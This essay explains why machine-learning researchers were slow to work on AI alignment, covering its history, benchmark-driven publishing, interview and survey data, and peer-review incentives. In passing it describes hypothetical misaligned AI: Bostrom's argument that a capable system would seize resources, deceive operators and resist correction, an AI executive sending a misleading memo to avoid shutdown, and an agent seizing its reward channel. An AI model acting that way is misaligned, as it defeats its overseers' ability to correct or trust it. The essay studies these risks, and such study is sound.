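# Why machine-learning researchers were slow to take up AI alignment, and what benchmarks did to draw them in

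## What alignment is, and how machine-learning research is done

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. People had argued about alignment in public since the early 2000s, and by the start of 2015 there was a well-known book on it, a research institute and an open letter signed by famous machine-learning researchers. Yet hardly any machine-learning researchers wrote papers about it. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts the papers at three leading conferences and finds 9 on AI safety among the 2,701 accepted in 2019, or 0.3 per cent. Dedicated safety organisations or funders backed five of the nine.

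The count of nine is too low as a measure of activity. A language model sorted each paper by its title and abstract, under rules that kept work on fairness, truthfulness and explanation out of the safety class. The count also leaves out workshops (smaller meetings that run beside a conference) and papers that were only posted online. ICLR, one of the three conferences, hosted a whole workshop on safe machine learning that year, which Krakovna, a co-organiser, describes in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019). But even ten times as many papers would have been only about 3 per cent of the total, and by the same rules the share had reached 8.3 per cent by 2026, so the low early share still needs explaining.

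### Alignment and AI safety

A 2002 experiment illustrates the problem. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe it in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, citing a paper by Bird and Layzell. The experiment used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal. A genetic algorithm generates many candidate designs, keeps those that score best and varies them. The resulting design used the circuit board's tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. Its output oscillated, so it met the stated objective, but it was useless as an oscillator because it would presumably have stopped working once someone switched off the other computers.

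The algorithm had worked correctly. The experimenters wanted a circuit that generates a signal, but their objective rewarded any circuit that outputs one, and the search found a circuit that did so without generating the signal itself. Soares and Fallenstein add that the algorithm would not have found this trick on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. A careful engineer would have tested it on such a board and missed the problem. They worry that a more capable system can find shortcuts that its programmers could not have imagined, let alone tested for.

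Soares and Fallenstein use the word "aligned" only for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. People now use the word for systems of any ability, as in the definition above.

AI safety is the wider field that studies how to prevent harm from AI, and alignment is one part of it. In *How we define AI safety*, the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-tracking project, defines the field very broadly as research on making AI systems perform their intended functions, with minimal side effects, in real-world conditions. This includes work on a camera system that fails in fog, or one that an attacker fools with a doctored image. In both cases, the system may have the right objective but not be good enough at achieving it outside the laboratory.

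Krakovna's workshop divided safety into specification (defining the purpose of the system), robustness (keeping it working under disturbance) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in operation). Most of alignment falls under specification. Her scheme also puts fairness there, whereas the count of 2019 papers treats it as a separate category. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe two communities that both use the word alignment but focus on different problems. Safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers ask whose values and interests the objective represents. Any figure for how much safety research there is therefore depends on whose definition it uses.

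### Who first posed the problem, and in what form

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term "Friendly AI" for a system that would benefit humanity. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent artificial mind would need, though nobody could build one at the time. In 2008 Oxford University Press published his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in a volume on global catastrophes.

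The idea spread from the fringe to the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, where a student in an ordinary AI course could have come across it. The textbook describes Yudkowsky's proposal that designers should build friendliness in from the start, while recognising that their own designs may be flawed. Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* was already quoting the passage in 2013.

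Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Whatever goal a system has, if it outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, it can usually reach that goal better with more resources, and it is less likely to reach it if people switch it off or rewrite the goal. So even without malice or lust for power, it has a reason to take resources that people are using, deceive its operators and resist correction. The argument depends heavily on the inference that what is true of most possible goals is also true of the goals a real system would end up with. In 2014 researchers had hardly any way to test that inference.

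MIRI took a mathematical approach. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced the institute's research agenda on 23 December of that year. The agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, is the text that contains the oscillator story. They ask how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. They argue that the stakes are too high to rely on testing and a gut feeling, and that people would also need a formal understanding of why the system should behave well.

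Soares and Fallenstein wanted an understanding of general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon provided for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves and works back from the outcomes. No computer could run that search in full, but the description gave programmers the concepts they needed to judge practical shortcuts.

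One of their open problems concerns a system whose goal is to have as much diamond in the world as possible, with diamond defined by its atomic structure. The system's own model of the world might be a program that describes physics in quantum terms and has no ready-made entry for "atom". The problem is how the system could find diamond in that model. This is a real question, and a person can work on it with pencil and paper, but it is much harder to see what experiment a machine-learning laboratory would run.

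They also chose their topics partly because few others were working on them. They left out program verification, which they call absolutely crucial to reliable software, because an active community was already studying it. This made sense for a small institute, but it meant that few mainstream researchers would recognise their own work in the agenda. The early field as a whole had a similar focus. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a chronology of documented events, lists only nine events for 2005–2013 and classes six of them as foundations and strategy. MIRI's kind of research has also remained rare at the big conferences. The paper count quoted above has 27 papers on agent foundations among 2,328 on safety between 2019 and 2026. MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024, and Soares, now its president, urges governments to halt the development of superintelligent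 AI, as Geo News reported in *Ex-Google engineer stops saving for retirement* (2026).

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, gave the concern a standing that MIRI lacked, since much of the field had learned from his textbook. His version also looked more like machine learning. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) adapts it into a test of whether a system is designed to treat human preferences as uncertain and can learn them. The designer then does not have to write human values down, because the machine infers them from what people do. Machine-learning researchers at least know how to start on the task of inferring a hidden quantity from observed behaviour.

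In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit, gathered researchers and donors in Puerto Rico. The open letter that followed, its *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. It recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial", says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and never mentions extinction. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, dates the letter to 11 January and counts over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories. Signatories came to include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three people most closely associated with deep learning (the training of large neural networks), as well as Ilya Sutskever and the founders of DeepMind. Within days Elon Musk had promised $10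 million for research grants, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

So by 2015 ignorance is a poor explanation for the slow response, at least among the field's leaders, who had signed a letter calling the problem important and timely. But signing it didn't commit them to changing research topics, and the letter also covered economics, law and computer security, so most signatories could read it as support for work they already did.

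Other prominent researchers thought the worry premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-remembered dismissal in Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, which the robotics site Robohub listed on 27 February 2015. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, where he said he had no objection to a committee on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it".

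Translation programs had by then taken in far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, and they still translated worse than people. This suggested to Ng that human-level AI would need quite different algorithms. He said evil machines might be hundreds or thousands of years off, and added, "I don't know how to productively work on that." Not knowing how to work on the problem could be a fair objection even if his dates were wrong, because a researcher who expected powerful AI within twenty years might still have had no idea what to do about it. Ng was also answering a different argument from Bostrom's. He spoke of software turning evil and of sentience, but the radio that passed for an oscillator was neither evil nor sentient.

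He has held to the first claim more firmly than to the second. In September 2026 he called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. But by then he did see something to work on. NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) reports that he acknowledged "important engineering work to be done to corral the AI systems".

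### How machine-learning research works

Which problems researchers see as worth working on depends a good deal on how the field publishes. Researchers usually post a finished result first as a preprint, a paper that no reviewer has yet checked, on the public server arXiv. Formal publication takes months, and the field moves too fast for people to wait, so they read preprints and hear about the important ones from colleagues or on social media.

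The preprint spreads the result, and publication at a conference then gives it standing. In most sciences journals do this, but in machine learning they matter little, and a conference paper is a full article that can establish a researcher's career. Only a few conferences give a paper this standing. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accept work of every kind, and the figure of 9 in 2,701 comes from these three. CVPR covers computer vision, and ACL and EMNLP cover language. *Learning representations of learning representations* (2024) notes that in 2024 ICLR shared second place with NeurIPS in Google Scholar's citation-based ranking, behind CVPR. *Whose Safety?* (2026) calls the big machine-learning and language conferences "mainstream" venues because they host most of the peer-reviewed technical work on safety. When Dean and colleagues described AI safety in 2021, the field had no independent conference.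 It had workshops and panels at the large conferences, and a workshop paper counts for much less than a main-conference paper.

Each submission goes to a handful of anonymous reviewers, most of whom are researchers with submissions of their own. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accept between 20 and 30 per cent of what they receive. Researchers dispute how well the reviewers' decisions track quality, but they still write with the reviewers in mind. After publication, researchers measure a paper's success by its citations, the number of later papers that refer to it. A small fraction of papers receives most of the citations, and the typical paper gets few.

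The field also splits into subfields, each with its own problems and habits. Computer vision was for a long time the largest by citations, followed by language processing, with robotics and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) well behind. Vision drew people who had no special interest in pictures, because a method that helped a network classify images often also helped with speech or text. Alignment now at least has a place among official conference subject areas. *AI CV top conference paper distribution* (2026), abinzzz's tally of these areas on a personal web page, lists one that groups alignment with fairness, safety, privacy and "societal considerations".

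A typical paper in any of these subfields proposes a new method, tests it on a well-known problem and reports a better score. The problem is called a benchmark, which is a fixed task or dataset with an agreed score for comparing methods. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is the classic example. The metric is the rule that turns a system's behaviour on the benchmark into a number. For ImageNet, it is usually the share of test images for which the system's first guess is right. Researchers also report the share for which the right label is among its first five guesses, and the same system scores higher on that metric. The baseline is the score of a simple or existing method, which the new method has to beat. A leaderboard publicly ranks methods by their score on one benchmark.

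With these parts in place, the work follows a routine. A doctoral student downloads the dataset, changes how a network learns, trains it, and compares its accuracy with the baseline on images the network has not seen. If accuracy improves, the student can probably publish a paper. Even a reviewer who does not know the student or like the idea can see the improvement in the table of results. If accuracy does not improve, the student finds out within days or weeks and tries something else.

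Alignment, as its advocates posed it in 2014, had no such routine, with no dataset to download and no baseline to beat. Soares and Fallenstein did want a metric, and as an example of the type they cited the "universal measure of intelligence" that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed in 2007. It adds up the reward that an agent would collect across all computable environments, giving more weight to the simpler ones. Nobody can calculate that sum exactly, even in principle. Soares and Fallenstein also thought it measured the wrong thing, since an agent could score very well by seizing control of the channel through which it observes its reward, much as the radio had done well by borrowing its signal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016, was the first prominent attempt to restate the problem in terms that a machine-learning laboratory could use.

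## What machine-learning researchers said when asked about alignment

In early 2022, more than five years after *Concrete Problems* came out, most of the researchers in one sample from the leading conferences had never heard of alignment. In February and March of that year Vael Gates, who supported safety research but was not an AI researcher, interviewed 97 people about the future of AI and its risks. Gates chose 92 of them from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and found the other five through recommendations. Some 76 per cent had heard of AI safety, and 41 per cent of alignment.

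Even the 76 per cent figure may be too high. Marius Hobbhahn talked about AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics while he was a student in Tübingen, and he often met people who took the term to mean fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI.

Most of Gates's interviewees were early in their careers. Their median age was about 30, two thirds worked only in academia, and 38 were doctoral students. Their answers are better evidence about the slow response than the famous signatures on the 2015 letter, because these were the people who would have had to change research topics.

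### Why many of them rejected the argument

Gates asked each researcher to imagine an AI system running a company. Its owner tells it to maximise profit, but also to avoid exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Researchers find it hard to turn wishes like these into a formula that a machine can optimise, and Gates suggested that this might not change. Gates then asked whether a highly intelligent system would therefore fail to do exactly what its designers intended, and whether that would be dangerous.

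At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 researchers accepted this argument, while 40 never did and two gave no answer. Counting everyone who ever agreed overstates support for the argument, because 58 people called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have said both. They were thinking aloud about a question that was new to many of them. Of the 55 who accepted the argument, 30 had not heard of alignment before, so a few minutes of explanation was enough for them to agree, at least when speaking to the person explaining it.

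The most common objection was that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of building AI. The people who coded the transcripts grouped quite different remarks under this heading, so its rank doesn't mean much. Other interviewees pointed out that humans are badly aligned too. Some expected testers to catch the failures before release, some thought designers would choose a better objective, and some said alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

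The point about perfection is hard to dismiss, because people use imperfect technology all the time and Gates, in presenting the argument, moved quickly from "not exactly what the designers intended" to "dangerous". The appeal to testing is weaker, because testers find a fault only if they think to look for it, and few would have looked for a radio in an oscillator. The comparison with human beings works only if an AI system has roughly the power of a person, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

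Several of these objections are also reasons to leave the work to someone else. A vision researcher who expects developers to fix alignment as they go can agree that the problem is real and keep working on vision. Many of the interviewees assumed that AI companies, governments or society at large were already handling the problem, or would be by the time it mattered.

Gates also put a version of Bostrom's argument to them. In it, the AI executive notices that its plans fail whenever people shut it down, so it sends them a one-page memo that leaves out some of the facts. Nobody gave it the goal of surviving, but staying switched on helps it reach the goal it has. Again 55 people accepted the argument at some point, and 36 did not. The doubters mostly said that nobody would write the objective that way, or that people or other AI systems would be monitoring the system. The first reply partly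 misses the point, since Bostrom's argument covers objectives that never mention survival. The second is better, though in the example the system is deceiving its overseers.

Opinion seemed to vary by subfield, though the groups were small. Gates's team labelled each person's field in two ways, once from the interview and once from personal websites and Google Scholar profiles. Among computer-vision researchers, 62 per cent under the first labelling never accepted the alignment argument, and 57 per cent under the second. The figures for language researchers were almost the same. In reinforcement learning, only about 30 per cent never accepted it under either labelling. This may be because people in reinforcement learning write reward functions, and many have probably watched an agent collect reward in a way they didn't intend, while a vision researcher with a labelled photograph has little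 reason to doubt the objective. But these figures can change a lot with the labelling. In the deep-learning group, the share who never accepted the argument was 55 per cent under the first labelling and 35 per cent, or 9 of 26 people, under the second.

If the pattern among vision researchers is real, it matters for explaining the slow response to alignment, because vision was the most cited subfield. Vision researchers were also the least likely to have heard of AI safety.

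Doubt about the argument went together with doubt that very capable AI would arrive at all. Gates described a system that could do every human job, including chief executive and scientist. Three quarters of the interviewees said at some point that people would eventually build one, but only 32 per cent of that group expected it within 50 years. Another 22 per cent of the whole sample thought it would never happen, most often because they couldn't see current progress leading to it. The interviews took place about nine months before the release of ChatGPT, and none of the language researchers interviewed gave a date within 50 years. These views were not very firm. Of the 30 people who said "never" at some point, nine later gave a date in the same conversation.

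Researchers' forecasts have since moved much earlier. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest in a series of surveys, led by Katja Grace since 2016, of people who publish at the leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives the year by which respondents saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the newest one, which Grace ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. When asked instead about automating every occupation, respondents to the newest survey gave 2098. The 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that readers shouldn't rely on the exact dates, but the trend is clear enough.

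A small online poll also supports this. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that only 3.9 per cent thought human-level general AI was impossible, while 22.3 per cent thought it already existed. So "it's too far off to think about" was a common reason in 2022 but would be an unusual one now.

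Another reason, which has lasted better, is that researchers worried more about other dangers. Seventeen of Gates's interviewees said they worried more about people misusing AI than about AI pursuing the wrong goal, and 11 thought the danger smaller than other large risks that humanity faces. Most of the academics Hobbhahn talked to found a government building a surveillance state with AI much more plausible than an AI system causing harm that nobody intended. In the newest AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent of respondents thought AI making false information easier to spread was cause for substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Respondents to the Cybernews poll also mostly thought the major risks came from how people might use AI and from its effects on society. Researchers with these priorities could care a great deal about AI's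 harms and still have no particular reason to work on alignment.

### Accepting the argument and still saying no

One result from Gates's interviews suggests that overcoming researchers' disbelief would not have been enough to bring them into alignment research.

Gates asked researchers whether they would work on alignment, and 55 gave some kind of answer. Thirteen were interested and three already worked on it. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more about the problem first, and many wanted a more specific research question or some incentive to take it up. Those who declined tended to say that it was not their problem, since they had other priorities, skills and positions. Some wanted to see examples of alignment failures in current systems first. Others felt they were too far from the forefront of the field to be a good fit.

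Fifty people answered both the question about working on alignment and the one about the alignment argument. Of those who accepted the argument, 68 per cent said no to working on alignment, as did 69 per cent of those who did not accept it.

The sample is too small to show whether belief made a difference. The two percentages are nearly equal, but they stand for 25 of 37 people and 9 of 13, and one more refusal among the 13 would have raised the second figure to 77 per cent. The margin of error on the gap between the groups is roughly 30 points in either direction, so the data are nearly as consistent with belief mattering a lot as with it not mattering.

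Gates also tended not to ask the question of people who had rejected the arguments or thought that general AI would never come, so as not to frustrate them. Two thirds of those who accepted the alignment argument have a recorded answer, compared with one third of those who didn't, so the 13 sceptics in the comparison were probably the more open-minded ones. If the other 27 would all have refused, the refusal rate among sceptics would have been 90 per cent, well above the 68 per cent among believers. In the full sample, 22 per cent of those who accepted the argument were interested in working on alignment or already doing so, compared with 10 per cent of those who didn't accept it, though this counts everyone without an answer as uninterested.

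So Gates's numbers can't show that belief was irrelevant, but they are decent evidence that it was insufficient. Of the 37 people who accepted the argument and answered the question, 25 still said no, and this evidence doesn't depend on the comparison with the sceptics.

The way the team coded the answers weakens even this a little. One person did most of the coding with help from Gates, both could see everything else the interviewee had said, and nobody checked all the codes systematically. But a coder who expected believers to be keener would probably have produced a difference between the groups, so that expectation is a poor explanation for the lack of one. The team's choice of what to count as a "no" is a bigger worry. Gates worded the question in many ways, from "would you take any actions" to "what would motivate you". Some interviewees thought it was about safety in general and replied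 that they already worked on something like robustness or privacy, and the team counted these answers as a no. That is right if the question is about alignment as its advocates understood it, but it means that some people counted as refusing thought they were saying yes.

Beliefs about timing may have mattered more than the argument. Interviewees who expected general AI later were less likely to be interested in working on alignment, and the three already working on it all expected general AI within 50 years. None of those who thought general AI would never come were interested, though answers are recorded for only about five of them.

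Four of the 13 interested people had not accepted the alignment argument. That is a tiny number, but it shows that researchers can take up a problem without sharing the fears of the people who posed it, and a good technical question might be enough to interest them.

Five to six months later, Gates's team wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15 per cent (12 people) said it had led them to do anything new in their work. The question was yes-or-no, so a yes could mean changing a project or just reading a paper. Both figures are probably too high, since people were replying to the team that had interviewed them and might have wanted to be kind.

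None of the 12 people who reported a new action had said they were interested in working on alignment. They had either said no or have no answer on record. The 11 interested people who replied to the follow-up all reported no new action. At the average rate, one or two of them should have reported something, so this could easily be chance, but stated interest did not predict who would act in this group. People who had accepted the argument were also less likely to report a lasting effect on their beliefs. Some 45 per cent of them did, against about 60 per cent of everyone else, perhaps because their views had less room to change.

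### Which explanations they liked

Some advocates suspected that they were presenting the case badly. Gates and Collin Burns tested this in a pilot study, in which 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR 2021 rated several introductions to AI safety. They scored each one from one to seven on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

Readers liked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, best. A talk by Gates about the interviews and an article by Sam Bowman came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Readers liked essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith least, although both were popular with people who already worried about AI risk. On the whole, readers preferred technical writing by and for machine-learning researchers. In their comments they complained about philosophical approaches,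 speculation and an emphasis on fear or extinction. They wanted empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers.

When Gates published the results, several people objected that the test had measured how much researchers liked each piece, rather than how much it persuaded them. Steinhardt's series is mainly about how AI systems change in kind as they grow. It barely mentions alignment, doesn't explicitly claim that AI might wipe out humanity, and discusses risk only in part of the last of its four posts. A reader could enjoy and agree with all of it without changing anything about their work. On this view, the researchers disliked the claim Cotra and Carlsmith were making rather than the way they put it, and an essay that didn't mention alignment might have won. One critic suggested asking readers how much each piece had changed their minds, which would have been a better question.

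The author's name may also have affected readers' judgments. A reader might find the same argument "speculative" from an unknown author but thought-provoking from a respected colleague. Nobody swapped the names to check, but Gates agreed that status was probably important. The materials included a talk by Gates, and the participants knew who was running the study. Gates didn't think this had helped the talk, because people seemed happy to criticise it.

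The complaints are better evidence than the ranking, because they recur elsewhere. Some of the interviewees had said something close to "Show me evidence" when they asked for examples from current systems. Hobbhahn reached much the same view from his own conversations. People took him less seriously when he opened with human extinction, and were more likely to be interested when he opened with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing what happens inside a trained network. They also took papers seriously, even preprints, but tended to ignore blog posts.

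Hobbhahn's account is one advocate's impression, and he had no script and no record of who said what. The conversations he counted ranged from short chats at a poster to invited talks. He thought the professors he met were the most dismissive, perhaps because they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing, but he warned that he had talked to only a handful. He also found that the conversations got easier over the years, which could be because AI had improved enough for people to picture the danger, or because he had become more senior and better at explaining it.

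### Wanting more safety research

Most researchers say yes when asked only whether there should be more safety research. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019, and 68 per cent wanted AI safety to be a higher priority, compared with 47 per cent in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 round of Grace's survey, reports broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks deserves more priority. In the newest round, according to Portfolio, 72 per cent favoured more or much more safety research.

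Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and published the results in 2025. He found that 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's point about resources and shutdown, which is one of the main arguments for that concern. The many who shared the concern without recognising the term may have known the idea under another name, or may have had other catastrophes in mind, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed virus.

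| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 machine-learning researchers | Priority of AI safety | 68% wanted more |
| Gates, 2022 | 55 of 97 interviewees | Would you work on alignment? | 13 interested, 3 already doing so |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2023 | 2,778 authors at leading AI venues | Priority of research on reducing AI's risks | Broad agreement on more |
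| AI Impacts survey in Portfolio, 2024 | 1,580 authors at leading AI venues | Amount of AI safety research | 72% wanted more or much more |
| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed |

These percentages measure different things. Research on reducing AI's risks covers far more than alignment, and a respondent might ask for more of it because they want better defences against deepfakes. The people who answered may also be unrepresentative. For the newest survey, Grace sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent. She then removed replies from people invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues she took the names from.

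A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the previous survey, to which 15 per cent had responded, and that they would have answered differently. Grace and her co-authors checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. That reduces the concern about differences the team could observe, but it can't rule out a difference in how worried people were. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies more generally that people underrate the survey's methods because they misunderstand it. Even so, the share of all researchers who want more safety research could well be lower than 72 per cent.

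If the surveys are roughly right, there was a wide gap between what researchers said about safety and what they published. In 2019, 68 per cent of Zhang's respondents wanted safety to have a higher priority, but only 0.3 per cent of papers at the three big conferences were about it. That difference is too large for any plausible definition of safety to explain.

Researchers could want more safety research without planning to do it themselves, just as people can support cancer research without thinking of becoming oncologists. There was very little safety research in 2019, so a researcher could have wanted many more papers on it and still expected nearly all of the field's papers to be on something else. Asking for more safety research also requires nothing of a respondent, whereas taking it up means giving up another project. The respondents to the newest survey did not agree on slowing AI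 down, which would require sacrifices. About a third preferred faster progress over the next five years, a third preferred slower, and most of the rest liked the current pace.

Researchers can also take a risk seriously without it being their main concern. In the newest survey, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Yet Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. The two studies used different samples and methods. Still, what researchers raise unprompted is probably a better guide to what they will spend years on than the probability they give when asked.

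Approval of safety research also does little to explain the field's later growth. The share of respondents who wanted more of it rose only from 68 to 72 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while the share of safety papers at the three conferences grew about 25-fold between 2019 and 2026. The two surveys used different samples, and wanting more safety research than there was in 2024 is a larger demand than wanting more than there was in 2019. But a clear majority already approved of safety research when hardly anyone was doing it, so something else must have changed.

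Gates's interviews show the same gap on a smaller scale. Of the 41 people who discussed what they would change about their colleagues' attitudes, 18 wanted them to care more about ethics or safety. Hobbhahn found that even academics who agreed that safety was a very big problem, and knew they could contribute, rarely did anything differently. Many wanted to make their existing topic sound more like safety. He thought this was understandable for doctoral students, who had to publish to stay in academia and knew that reviewers might not take a safety paper seriously.

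## How peer review, hiring and separate communities discouraged alignment work

The doctoral students Hobbhahn met had a practical reason to stay away from safety. A student has a few years to build a publication record, and employers often judge researchers by how many papers they have at top conferences. *The NIPS Experiment* (Price, 2014) called getting into these conferences "hugely important for our careers". *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reported that companies had begun to use these papers in performance reviews too.

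Each paper has to get past three or four reviewers, who are unpaid and usually short of time. They have to justify their verdict to the authors and to the senior researcher overseeing the paper, and they can justify acceptance by pointing to a better score on a known benchmark. If a paper instead proposes a way to make an agent accept correction from its programmers, the reviewer has to decide whether the problem is real, whether the authors have stated it sensibly and whether their solution works. A reviewer who doubts any of these can reject the paper without finding a mistake in it.

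### Two invented students

A made-up example illustrates how much this could matter. Two students each have four years. One improves methods on an established benchmark and finishes a paper every eight months. The other works on an alignment problem with no agreed score and needs a year per paper, because the student must also build a test and argue that it measures something important. Each student submits every paper to at most two conferences, and reviewers are half as likely to accept an alignment paper as a benchmark paper. All these numbers are invented, including the difference in acceptance rates, which is a guess and crucial to the result.

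| Invented figures | Benchmark student | Alignment student |
|---|---|---|
| Papers finished in four years | 6 | 4 |
| Chance of acceptance at each conference | 30% | 15% |
| Chance of acceptance within two attempts | 51% | 28% |
| Expected number of accepted papers | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Chance of at least three accepted papers | 67% | 7% |
| Chance of no accepted papers | 1% | 27% |

If a good research job requires three accepted papers, the first student will probably qualify and the second almost certainly won't. Reviewers cause only part of the difference. Even if they accepted alignment papers at the same 30 per cent rate, the second student would expect to have two papers accepted while the first had three, because each alignment paper takes longer.

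Real students probably don't make this calculation, or make it badly. When the organisers of NeurIPS 2021 asked authors to estimate their papers' chances of acceptance, the median answer was about 70 per cent, but the conference accepted about 26 per cent. Students are more likely to learn from supervisors and older students which kinds of paper succeed.

Citations add to the incentive to work on benchmarks. Anyone who later tries to beat a benchmark result has to cite it as a baseline, while in 2016 there were few researchers who might follow up on an alignment paper. The argument applies less to professors with permanent jobs, whose careers can survive a few rejections. But they rely on students to do much of the work, and the students need papers.

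### How consistent reviewers are

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the programme of NIPS (now NeurIPS), sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed about the other 43.

Each committee rejected about 50 per cent of the papers the other accepted. The often-repeated figure of 57 per cent is an estimate Price published within days of the conference. He knew that the committees had disagreed on 43 papers, but not how many each had accepted, so he assumed the target rate of 22.5 per cent, or 37 to 38 papers. They had actually accepted 43 and 44. With so few accepted papers, the true rate could be anywhere from a little under 40 to a little over 60 per cent. Committees choosing at random would have rejected about three quarters of each other's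 picks.

When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, the conference had grown more than fivefold. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent, and that each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. It also reports that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. The committees chose 29 and 25 papers for the most prestigious presentations, and only three papers were on both lists.

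The problem seems to have persisted. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated from public review scores that two ICLR committees would disagree 20 to 25 per cent of the time in 2017–2025, with no robust trend. The estimate comes from one independent researcher's statistical model, which somewhat overstated reviewers' consistency when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment.

Noise like this can't explain on its own why students avoided alignment. If reviewers had decided at random, an alignment paper would have had the same chance as any other. The experiments also measured disagreement about the same paper, not whether reviewers were harder on some topics. Cortes and Lawrence even see some good in inconsistency, because when reviewers make different mistakes, no type of paper gets shut out everywhere. An unlucky author can try the next conference. But a student with four papers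 to submit depends more on luck than a student with six, so noise favours projects that produce papers quickly.

In 2014 the NIPS reviewers gave each paper a quality score from one to ten and separately judged whether it might have a major impact. The correlation between the two committees' scores was 0.55 for quality but only 0.27 for impact, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Some of that gap may arise because the impact score had only two values, which makes a high correlation harder to get. Still, an author writing about alignment in those years needed reviewers to agree that the problem was important, and they seem to have agreed on importance even less than on quality. A post on the machine-learning blog hunch.net, also called *The NIPS experiment*, similarly suggests that NIPS was a broad conference whose reviewers disagreed about what mattered.

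The 2014 instructions to reviewers also illustrate the difficulty an alignment paper would have had. They explain that a paper can score high on impact but low on quality, or the reverse, and one of their examples is a paper with "not enough evaluation" that could still lead to new directions of research. Acceptance depended mainly on the quality score, so a paper that introduced a problem but had no good way to measure progress on it could be rejected even if the reviewers saw its promise.

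The scores were also of little use for predicting which accepted papers other researchers would build on. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between accepted papers' quality scores and their citations. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

### Reviewers also like novelty and theory

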